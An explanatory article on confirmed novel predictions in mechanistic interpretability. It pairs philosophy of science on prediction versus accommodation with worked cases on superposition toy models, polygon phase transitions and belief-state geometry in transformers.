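# Confirmed novel predictions from mechanistic interpretability

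## What counts as a confirmed novel prediction

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the algorithms in its weights and activations. A neural network is a large mathematical function, and its weights are the function's adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the outputs fit the training data better. Engineers choose the shape of the function and the data, but nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes networks as grown rather than built, and points out that researchers therefore typically do not know how a network performs its task, even though they can read every number in it and repeat any experiment on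 it exactly.

Someone who studies a network for long enough will usually find an explanation that fits what it did, but that explanation may still be false. Two teams have published plausible explanations of the same network that contradict each other. One way to test an explanation is to work out what else would have to be true if it were right, and then check. In the smeared-key experiment, for instance, researchers at the AI company Anthropic changed a network's design to make a mechanism they had described easier to form. As they had expected, the jump in performance that they attributed to the mechanism came earlier. Philosophers of science were debating how much this kind of success should count long before AI existed, and they still disagree.

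### Networks and the tools for studying them

Many of the networks that researchers study are language models, which predict how a text continues. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result back to them. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

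A layer contains attention heads and an MLP. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head scores the current and earlier positions for relevance and copies in a blend of their information, weighted by the scores. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers favour because it is public and fairly small, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in total. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It consists of many simple units, called neurons, that respond more or less strongly to the list of numbers at that position. Activations are the numbers that all these parts produce while the network runs. They change with every input, while the network's weights stay fixed after training.

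A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, which is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across those numbers. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word both for the property in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and for the network's internal representation of it. Early work on image networks suggested that single neurons might represent single properties, such as redness or a vertical edge. Many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated properties, which led to the hypothesis of superposition, that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In one well-known circuit,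 a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small picks "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

To find features, researchers often start with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder, which doesn't require them to choose properties in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large set. Researchers then name each feature based on the inputs that activate it. These names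 are hypotheses, and the features are too, to some extent, because separate training runs can yield different ones.

Other tools interfere with the network while it runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activations to zero, to see what the network can no longer do. Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", copy one layer's activations from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, that layer carried the information that distinguished the landmarks. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change the output. For instance, a model may start to answer in French when the direction for French is added.

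Even when an intervention works, its effect can fit several accounts of what a component does, as Hu and colleagues point out. Other components may partly compensate for an ablated one, and the result of patching can depend on how the experimenter alters the input and scores the output. Hu and colleagues advise stating the operation that a component supposedly performs and using it to predict where an effect should appear, which quantities should change and which should stay the same.

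### Progressive programmes and novel facts

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if its supporters can specify in advance an observation that would refute it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought this too simple, because scientists do not readily abandon a theory when an observation contradicts it (*Science and Pseudoscience*, 1973). If a planet strays from its Newtonian path, they question their assumptions about the atmosphere or suspect an unseen planet long before they doubt Newton's theory. Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, each with a hard core of claims that its members protect and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails.

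On this view, adjusting a theory is legitimate if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, called a series of theories theoretically progressive if each new one predicts some novel, previously unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions also come true. A series that fails on either count is degenerating. Lakatos used Newton's programme as his model of success. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to calculate when a comet would return, and it did, after both men had died. Lakatos considered Marxism a failure because its early predictions were bold but false, and its supporters devised explanations for each failure after the event.

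Interpretability fits Lakatos's scheme fairly well. The hard core includes the claim that networks compute with features people can understand, and the protective belt includes the function a paper assigns to a particular attention head. When a prediction about the head fails, researchers reasonably keep the core and revise their account of what the head does. Lakatos would have asked whether the revised account predicts anything new.

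He was less clear about what makes a fact novel. His official requirement was that nobody had expected it, which is a test of timing, but in a footnote he let "prediction" include explaining things already known. Mercury's orbit shows why he wavered. It turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, and astronomers had known this for decades before Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right amount. Most people still count this in the theory's favour because, according to the usual account, Einstein had not used the fact to build the theory. Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it was not part of the problem that gave rise to the hypothesis. According to *On Novel Facts* (Carrier, 1988), John Worrall turned this into a rule against using the same fact first to construct a theory and then to support it. Philosophers call this property use-novelty,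 to distinguish it from temporal novelty. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, considers use-novelty clearly the better notion, because any benefit of predicting an unknown fact also exists when the fact was known but played no part in the theory.

A practical problem with use-novelty is that it makes a theory's standing depend on how its author arrived at it. Alan Musgrave objected in 1974 that two scientists could then deserve different credit for the same theory because they reached it by different routes. The route can also be impossible to recover. Carrier's example is Lavoisier's oxygen theory of combustion, which historians have variously traced to effervescence, a theory of gases, the composition of acids and the weight that metals gain when heated. Which fact is excluded as evidence for the theory depends on which of these accounts is right.

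Worrall later made the test depend less on biography by asking whether a theory needed the fact, regardless of what its author did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives his example from the wave theory of light, which does not itself specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can calculate the wavelength from the bright and dark fringes the light makes after passing through two slits. The fringes then support the claim about sodium, but only for someone who already has grounds to believe the wave theory. If the same wavelength also predicts the right pattern in a one-slit experiment, the wave theory itself gains support. Much interpretability work uses data to fill in values in the same way. A researcher who decides from a hundred prompts that an attention head tracks dates has assumed that the head tracks a single thing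 and used the prompts to determine what it is. Testing what the label predicts about quite different text would test that assumption as well.

### Overfitting, and the case against timing

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, offer a reason for caring about use that does not rest on anyone's private intentions. Data contain noise, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit the noise along with the pattern. It will then do worse on new data than a simpler theory that fitted the old data less closely. They imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie, who end up with the same data. Penny builds her theory on the first portion and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie has all the data in hand before she proposes anything. Sometimes an onlooker can score both theories directly, with a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike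 that estimates how well a model will predict:

$$\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid L(M)) - k$$

Here $L(M)$ is the best-fitting version of model $M$, and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters in $M$. If the scores are available, it doesn't matter who predicted what. If the onlooker cannot see the theories or does not know how the two scientists built them, Penny's success is a sign that she did not overfit, but there is no such sign for Annie.

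Interpretability research can easily overfit. Suppose a researcher tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small for a link with some property, using a test with a 5% false positive rate. Even if no head is linked to the property, about seven will pass, and each will come with examples that seem to support the link. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe to the extent that a false hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it. A link found by searching 144 heads has not passed a severe test until researchers find it again in fresh data.

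Against all this stands a view with a distinguished history, which is that evidence bears on a theory through a logical relation between the two and that the calendar has no part in it. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions well suited to "impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes called their peculiar virtue "altogether imaginary" and explained where the illusion comes from. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other ground for it, and that other ground does the work. Colin Howson added a simple counterexample to the idea that a theory gains nothing from facts that its author built it to fit. Draw tickets from an urn many times, putting each one back, and find that 60 per cent are black. The hypothesis that about 60 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well. There are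 networks for which something similar holds. If a network has so few possible inputs that a researcher can run every one, an explanation that reproduces all the outputs has no unseen inputs left to predict, and it would be perverse to hold that against it. (It could still be wrong about the steps in between, which is a separate matter.)

Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) lists Leibniz, Peirce and Kuhn among those who did give weight to timing. Maher supported their view with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, which come out in no evident order, then recites the results and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person writes down all hundred results in advance, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both hold the same theory on the same evidence, but almost anyone would bet more on heads if the person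 who called the tosses in advance said it. Maher explains that 99 lucky guesses in a row are so improbable that this person very likely has a reliable method. Marc Lange replied that if the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, the two people seem about equally worth listening to, even though only one of them predicted the tosses. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), argues that even Maher's own analysis reveals no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters.

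The position that survives these exchanges is weak predictivism, the view that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that supports a theory, such as a reliable method or freedom from overfitting. Someone who could check for that directly would need the prediction less. Readers of interpretability papers rarely can, because they see the explanation that survived but not the prompts, heads and scoring rules that the team tried along the way. They can therefore learn something from a dated prediction that they could not otherwise learn. Dellsén points out, however, that nobody can have doctored data to fit a hypothesis that did not yet exist. A team that announces a prediction and then does the measuring itself loses that safeguard.

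### Accuracy and fruitfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, carry the distinction over to interpretability and give each side of it a formula. For an explanation $E$, they define

$$\text{Accuracy}(E) = P(x_T \mid E), \qquad \text{Fruitfulness}(E) = P(x_I \mid E)$$

where $x_T$ is the data that researchers fitted the explanation to and $x_I$ is data that was not accessible when they made it. The subscripts stand for training and inference, and the comparison is with machine learning itself, where engineers fit a model to one set of examples and judge it on a set that they held back. Consider an "explanation" of a network that merely lists its outputs on 200 prompts. Its accuracy is perfect. On prompt 201 it offers nothing, so its fruitfulness is no better than a guess.

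The held-back data may resemble the old data or differ from it. In the milder case, it consists of observations that researchers could easily have made already, such as more prompts of the same sort. In the more demanding case, researchers use the explanation itself to look for conditions in which it should fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, which they measure as the logarithm of accuracy minus the complexity of the explanation. This measure is very close to Akaike's score, which also penalises complexity.

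Mercury's orbit is not in $x_I$, because it was accessible when Einstein built his theory, and it is not in $x_T$, because he did not fit the theory to it. Use-novelty classifies such cases better. By that standard, a novel prediction is a consequence of an account that its builders did not use in building it. A retrodiction is an account's explanation of something already known when it was built. Some retrodictions are use-novel, as Mercury's orbit arguably was, but it is harder to persuade an outsider that the known fact did not influence the account.

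### What one success can add

Bayes's theorem shows what the weight of a successful prediction depends on. Suppose someone gives an account of a network a probability of 0.3 before a test, and the account gives a certain result a probability of 0.9. Everything else that might be true of the network, including explanations that nobody has thought of, makes up the remaining 0.7. If these rivals give the result a probability of 0.6, then once the result comes in the probability of the account is

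$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.27}{0.69} \approx 0.39$$

Although the prediction came true, the account is still more likely wrong than right. If the result has a probability of only 0.1 under the rival accounts, the same calculation gives 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. This test is also riskier, because a failed prediction would have lowered the account's probability to 0.05, compared with 0.10 in the test where the rivals predicted much the same result.

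The formula doesn't include dates, which is Mill's and Keynes's point. But it does assume that the account gave the result a probability of 0.9 without being adjusted to fit it. If the researchers would have reworked the account to suit whatever they saw, it would have fit whether or not it was right, and an outsider who hears only that it fits should keep their probability that the account is right at 0.3.

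The same arithmetic shows why independence matters. A confirmation is more independent the less it relies on the people, data, models and methods that produced the account. Suppose a second test again has a 0.1 probability of success under the rival accounts, and no flaw in the first test could also have affected it. Success then raises the account's probability from 0.79 to 0.97. If someone instead reruns the same code on the same model and prompts, the second test shares every possible flaw of the first. A bug that produced the first result will produce it again, so the repeat would succeed whether or not the account is true, and the probability stays at 0.79. Most real repeats fall somewhere between these two cases. If a second success had a probability of 0.5 under the rival accounts, given the first, the account's probability would rise to 0.87.

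No one can justify a prior probability of exactly 0.3 that an account of a circuit is correct. The comparisons are more reliable than the numbers, and they suggest that ten repeats of an easy test, all with the same flaw, may be weaker evidence than one hard test that uses a different method.

### Five questions for each case

These considerations lead to five questions. The answers should not be added up into a score, because a single "no" can matter a great deal in one case and hardly at all in another.

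1. *Did the researchers state the prediction before anyone knew the result?* The best evidence is a dated public record. In medicine and psychology many researchers now preregister, which means that they file their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, and Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, argues that predictivists of every kind have reason to approve. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (2026), is more reserved: the practice makes it harder to bury null results or to hunt for significant ones, but only to some extent, and it leaves scientists' incentives as they were. Without such a record the reader has the authors' word for the order of events. Experiments on networks are often quick and cheap, so a team can run many and write up the one that worked.

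2. *Did they keep the result out of the account's construction?* An honest "yes" to the question about dates does not guarantee a "yes" here. A team may predict how a head will behave on new names after building its account on a long list of other names, and the new result is then barely distinguishable from data already in use. In the other direction, an old result can pass, as with Mercury, if the account did not need it.

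3. *Did rival accounts predict otherwise?* Musgrave, for all his doubts about biography, thought this the heart of novelty: a fact is novel if the best competing theory does not also imply it. It is what separates 0.39 from 0.79. The rival need not be an elaborate theory. Damage to almost any part of a network can make it perform worse, so "performance will fall if we ablate this head" is a weak prediction. A prediction of which particular mistake the network will then make is a good deal stronger.

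4. *Did other people test it?* People who have invested in an account are poor judges of whether a small repair to it is natural or a fudge, and they decide when a borderline result counts as a success. Dellsén's worry about doctored data applies to them too. Outside testers help most if they choose the test themselves; if they run the original team's code unchanged, they mainly rule out misreporting.

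5. *Did the test use a different model, different data or a different method?* Each guards against a different flaw. Fresh data guard against overfitting, and a second method guards against results that owe more to the tool than to the network, as can happen with patching. A different model tests how general the account is, and there the level of description matters. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm that a circuit carries out stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the particular heads that carried it out changed. A claim about head 7 in layer 9 can therefore fail in the next model along while the claim about the algorithm holds.

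## Predictions worked out on paper and checked in small networks

Most explanations of a network begin with studying it after training. If the network is very small, researchers can sometimes predict what it will learn. They choose the training data, calculate what a good solution would look like, and compare it with what training produces. The prediction can fail because the calculation may overlook a solution or training may settle on a worse one, so the comparison is a real test. However, researchers have usually picked a network simple enough for the mathematics to work.

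### Two features in one dimension

Superposition was still only a hypothesis when Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out to demonstrate it. Their network compresses a list of $n$ features into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore the original list:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

The matrix $W$ compresses the list $x$, and its transpose $W^T$ expands it again. Each column of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature. The bias $b$ adds a constant to each output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Every feature is zero with probability $S$, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The sparsity imitates real data, in which most features are usually absent (few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King, for example). Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each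 feature's importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second have importance $r \le 1$, and let each be active with probability $p = 1 - S$. The simplest version of the calculation fixes the bias at zero and allows only the weights 1, 0 and −1, which leaves the network two sensible options.

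The network can keep the first feature and drop the second, with $W = [1, 0]$. The first output is then always right, and the second is always zero. When the second feature is active, its square averages 1/3, so the expected loss is $rp/3$.

Or it can store the features in opposite directions, with $W = [1, -1]$, so that the single stored number is $x_1 - x_2$. If only one feature is active, the sign of that number shows which, and ReLU deletes the spurious negative value from the other output. Errors arise only when both are active. If the features are 0.9 and 0.4, the network stores 0.5 and outputs 0.5 and 0, and both outputs are off by 0.4, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability $p^2$, so this arrangement costs $p^2(1+r)/6$. Superposition is cheaper when

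$$\frac{p^2(1+r)}{6} < \frac{rp}{3}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

If the second feature is half as important as the first, the boundary is at $p = 2/3$. At $p = 0.5$, the loss is 0.063 with superposition and 0.083 if the second feature is dropped. At $p = 0.8$, dropping it gives the lower loss, 0.133 compared with 0.160. Without ReLU, storing the features in opposite directions would give a loss of $(1+r)p/3$, which is always more than the $rp/3$ from dropping the second feature. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about linear networks in general, which never benefit from storing more features than they have dimensions.

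Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss of these two arrangements and of a third, which drops the first feature and only makes sense when the second matters more. They then drew a phase diagram, a chart of which arrangement has the lowest loss as the features' relative importance varies from 0.1 to 10 and their activity varies from always active to active 1% of the time. The chart has sharp borders because the best arrangement changes where two of the loss formulas cross. They then made a second chart from trained networks, training ten at every point, discarding the worst and averaging the rest. It had the same abrupt changes, with a blurred patch near the point where the three regions meet.

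A chart like this can only compare arrangements that somebody thought of. For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compared four arrangements and left out the one in which all three features share the space. The two-feature chart was also incomplete. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved that case exactly, leaving out the bias, and found an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had not considered possible for independent features. Both weights are about $1/\sqrt{2}$ and have the same sign, so the network outputs half the sum of the two features as its estimate of each one. McGrath also found that the best weights can shift smoothly as sparsity changes, which explains the blurred patch.

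McGrath's arrangement has a loss of $(1+r)(p/3 - p^2/4)/2$. With $r = 0.5$ and $p = 2/3$, exactly on the boundary derived above, its loss is 0.083, while the other two arrangements both have a loss of 0.111. So with no bias, McGrath's arrangement is better than both dropping and superposition at the supposed border between them. With a bias, the network can output a dropped feature's average value instead of zero, which lowers the loss from dropping to $r(p/3 - p^2/4)$. McGrath's arrangement never has a lower loss than that, and the border between dropping and superposition moves from $p = 0.67$ to around 0.45. The calculation is a good guide to the kinds of solution that training finds and the direction in which sparsity pushes, but a poor guide to the exact position of the border unless it includes everything that the network can adjust.

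Several outsiders, working from an early draft, repeated the experiments on trained networks with their own code. They included McGrath, two researchers at OpenAI, and Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood also found that the phase diagram looks quite different with another function in place of ReLU.

The prediction has no dated record, and Elhage and colleagues had already seen pairs of features in opposite directions in trained networks when they suspected a sharp change. However, the formula for the border contains no number taken from those networks, so in that respect the account was not fitted to the result. A linear account predicts no superposition, and a gradual one predicts no sharp border. Elhage and colleagues invited other researchers to test the result, and those who did mostly used the same model and kind of data, although McGrath used a different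 method and Redwood varied the network.

### Polygons, and a prediction about them

The best-known pictures from the same paper have a different history. Elhage and colleagues trained larger networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and plotted the number of dimensions per stored feature as sparsity increased. They expected nothing in particular of the curve, and it stuck at 1 and at 1/2. To investigate, they defined the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

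$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The numerator measures how strongly the network stores feature $i$, and the denominator measures how much all the features, including $i$, overlap with the direction of $i$. Two features in opposite directions get 1/2 each. Three features that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle get 2/3 each, because each of the other two adds 1/4 to the denominator. When the team plotted every feature separately, the values clustered at those for a tetrahedron (3/4), a triangle (2/3), an opposite pair (1/2), a pentagon (2/5) and a square antiprism (3/8), which is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees.

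Elhage and colleagues then explained the shapes by analogy with the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel one another. If features are so sparse that only one is usually active, minimising the loss resembles this problem. The analogy accounts for the tetrahedron and the antiprism. It also suggests a cluster at 3/5, because five electrons form two triangular pyramids joined at the base, but no such cluster appeared. The five features instead formed a triangle, at 2/3 each, and a separate pair, at 1/2 each. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the five-electron solution is itself a triangle and a pair at right angles, so its corners are not all equivalent. This explanation is reasonable, but they gave it after seeing the data. The polygons are therefore a discovery that was explained afterwards. Elhage and colleagues also thought the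 geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly peculiar to their toy model.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, a team led from the University of Melbourne (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) later made a quantitative prediction about the polygons. They studied a version of the model with six features and two dimensions, in which exactly one feature is active at a time. They proved that several regular polygons are critical points, where the loss has no slope and training can slow down. They then used singular learning theory to predict which polygon should prevail as the amount of data increases. This theory is a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights can compute the same function.

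Ordinary training produces one network. A Bayesian analysis instead assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, given $n$ training examples. According to the theory, most of the probability lies near the arrangement with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n + c$$

Here $L$ is the arrangement's loss and $c$ is a constant. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures complexity. In the simpler cases it is half the number of independent directions in which a small change to the weights alters the loss. Since $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, the favored arrangement changes from a simple one to a more accurate one as the amount of data grows.

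A pentagon, which stores five of the six features, has a loss of 0.06874 and a coefficient of 7. A hexagon stores all six, with a loss of 0.04819 and a coefficient of 8.5. Chen and colleagues estimated that the constant is 2.75 higher for the hexagon. The two free energies are then equal when

$$-0.02055\,n + 1.5 \log n + 2.75 = 0$$

which gives $n \approx 601$. To check this, the team drew large samples of networks from the Bayesian distribution, using ten fresh datasets for each value of $n$. The majority changed from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples.

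The agreement is closer than the theory gives reason to expect. The formula is exact only as $n$ becomes very large, and Chen and colleagues say that the constants are not well understood. They assumed that the main contribution to the constants comes from the probabilities assigned to the weights before any data. Without the constants, the same equation puts the change at about 445 examples. The theory thus predicted the order of the polygons and the rough scale of the change, but the close agreement also depended on a plausible approximation of the constants.

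The prediction also concerned a distribution over networks, whereas ordinary training produces a single network. In ordinary training, Chen and colleagues saw networks move from squares to pentagons but never from a pentagon to a hexagon. They propose that every jump in training has a Bayesian counterpart, but allow that some Bayesian changes never occur in training. The missing jump is consistent with this hypothesis, but only because the hypothesis does not predict when training will follow the theory.

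The calculation and experiment were published together, so there is again no dated forecast. The losses and coefficients of both polygons were derived mathematically, not estimated from the sampled networks. If only the loss mattered, the hexagon would have been favoured for any amount of data, so the change from one polygon to the other counts against that rival account. A new team used a new method, but on a simplified form of the original model.

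### The geometry of belief

Another approach is to calculate what any good predictor must keep track of. Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of research on chaotic systems, does this for sequences. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used the theory to predict a pattern in the activations of transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

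The training data came from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few states and emits a token at each step, and an observer sees only the tokens. One of these models, Mess3, has three states, each with its own token. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the token of the state it is now in with probability 0.85, or either of the other two tokens with probability 0.075 each.

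Someone who knows these rules can work out how probable each state is from the letters so far. These probabilities are the observer's belief state. If the row of probabilities is $\eta$ and the next letter is $x$, Bayes's rule gives the new belief state:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state and printing $x$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If an observer begins with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees an A, the probabilities become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. A second A raises the first probability to 0.97. If the second symbol is a B instead, they become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

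Three probabilities that add up to 1 specify a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it. Repeating this produces copies within copies, so the possible belief states of Mess3 form a fractal. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to guess the next letter would contain this fractal.

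Their transformer had four layers. At each position it kept a list of 64 numbers, called the residual stream, to which every layer added its results. For every possible input of up to ten letters, the team recorded the final residual stream $a$ and calculated the correct belief state $b$. They used linear regression, the simplest kind of probe, to find the matrix $W$ and constant $c$ that made $Wa + c$ as close to $b$ as possible. The regression found a two-dimensional plane in the 64-dimensional space in which the activations traced the fractal.

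A regression with 64 input variables might produce a shape that the network does not contain, so the team ran several controls. The fractal was missing at the start of training and emerged gradually. When they fitted the regression to 20% of the text inputs, it placed the other 80% almost as accurately. When they shuffled the belief states among the text inputs, which kept the target shape but broke its link to the text, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

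These controls show that the fractal is in the activations, but they do not show that the network tracks beliefs beyond what its training requires. In Mess3, each belief state gives different probabilities for the next letter, so the belief state can be recovered from those probabilities. A network that stored only good next-letter predictions would therefore contain much the same information. This makes the fractal far less surprising, though it does not by itself guarantee that a linear map will recover it.

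The team's other process distinguishes the two accounts. It repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the sequence began can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. A network that kept only those probabilities would merge the states that share them, but this network represented them separately. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between their representations, and differences in next-bit probabilities accounted for 31%.

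In this stronger test, the geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all the layers, whereas for Mess3 it had appeared in the final residual stream alone. They explain that a network can discard distinctions near the output if the next token doesn't depend on them. That follows from the theory, which does not specify a layer, but a prediction that allows the pattern to be anywhere in the network is easier to satisfy. Combining the layers also gives the regression more freedom to fit the pattern, and they report shuffling and held-out controls only for Mess3.

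The prediction that the belief states would be represented linearly could also have failed. In a project that Shai and colleagues cite, Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the three-bit process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Training could have found a similar solution.

### From a pattern to a mechanism

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) looked in single-layer transformers for a circuit that updates beliefs, which Shai and colleagues had not claimed to find. Bayes's rule updates beliefs one token at a time, but an attention head processes the whole sequence at once and can only add up separate contributions from earlier tokens. The team calculated the best belief states that such a sum can produce. These form a different fractal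 from the correct belief states, and this fractal matched the activations after attention. The MLP then warped it into roughly the correct shape.

Before building this account, the team had already seen the unexpected fractal and noticed that attention to a token $k$ places back shrinks in proportion to $(1-3x)^k$, where $x$ is the probability of moving to a particular other state. If $x$ is 0.15, the factors for $k = 1$, 2 and 3 are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. This decay resembled their equations, which encouraged them to assume that attention carries out the constrained update. Because the decay helped to build the account, it cannot count as a novel prediction of it. But the account also implied that the vectors a head copies from two occurrences of the same letter must be parallel, with lengths inversely related to the attention they receive. The trained network matched this prediction, apart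 from a discrepancy in the size of the first two token embeddings, the lists the network starts with.

More impressively, Piotrowski and colleagues predicted that a transformer would need two attention heads to capture the geometry fully when $x$ exceeds 1/3. In that range $1-3x$ is negative, so a letter should count alternately for and against a state as it gets further back in the sequence. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot produce this pattern, but two heads that push in opposite directions can. As predicted, transformers with one head captured the geometry incompletely and predicted worse, and a second head fixed both problems. The improvement could have been expected just from assuming that bigger networks do better, but not that the heads would divide the work by copying opposite vectors and attending to alternate positions.

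The fit is close when the process prints its own state's letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and it worsens gradually outside that range. The 2024 experiment used 0.85, which is outside the range.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested two competing hypotheses in *Transformers learn factored representations*, a later paper from the same group. They ran five small processes side by side and gave every combination of outputs its own token, so that nothing in the 432 tokens revealed the five parts. Under the joint hypothesis, a network tracks the joint probability of all the hidden states, which takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions. Under the other, it tracks each process separately in its own two dimensions, at right angles to the rest, for a total of 10. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the activations, while the joint hypothesis predicted 135.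 The result also held in networks with 480 dimensions, which had ample room for the joint representation.

The joint hypothesis was a less plausible alternative than it appears from these numbers. A transformer's last step adds up contributions to the logarithm of each token's probability. If the five processes are independent, a token's probability is a product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A network that stored only next-symbol probabilities for the separate processes would need at most 12 dimensions at the output, so low dimensionality there is roughly what we should expect from an efficient predictor.

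The noisy version of the experiment is therefore more informative. The team replaced some tokens with random ones, which made evidence about one process relevant to the others, so tracking each process separately lost information. At every noise level, the networks still came to use only about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavier noise, they later used more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. Shai and colleagues had predicted that networks would tend to track the processes separately even where this is not optimal. This tendency might be part of a more general pattern, since Chen and colleagues also saw networks in their toy model move from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. In recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time, the result held only partly and became less distinct as the networks got wider.

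### Beyond data with known rules

All these experiments depend on researchers knowing the rules that generate the data, because without them there would be no exact shape to look for. The 2024 processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. Nobody can write down the states for ordinary language, and Shai and colleagues expect that there would be too many for the residual stream to give each its own dimension. A large model would have to compress its belief states, and the theory does not yet predict how.

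*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) kept a known rule while making the data more realistic. Jerpelea had Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents, steering it at every token along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new network on the text alone. A linear probe on its activations accounted for 49% of the variation in the ideal belief about which direction was active. The figure was 41% for a control network, whose training text used the same eight directions but jumped between them in any order. Most of the score therefore reflects the network's ability to recognise the eight kinds of text, and only the difference of 8 percentage points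 suggests that it had learned the order. As it should, the difference disappeared in passages before the first switch, where knowing the order doesn't help.

Jerpelea also tested whether the network arranges the eight states themselves in a ring. At first the average activations for the states formed a ring in the right order, but this could have been an artefact, because activations just after a switch may still carry traces of the previous state. That state is always a neighbour, so the traces alone would pull the averages into a ring. In text from before the first switch, the ring no longer appeared in the two main directions of variation. A more targeted search found it in another plane, where the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 ways to arrange eight states in a circle. This would rarely happen by chance, but Jerpelea turned to this search after the simpler one had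 failed.

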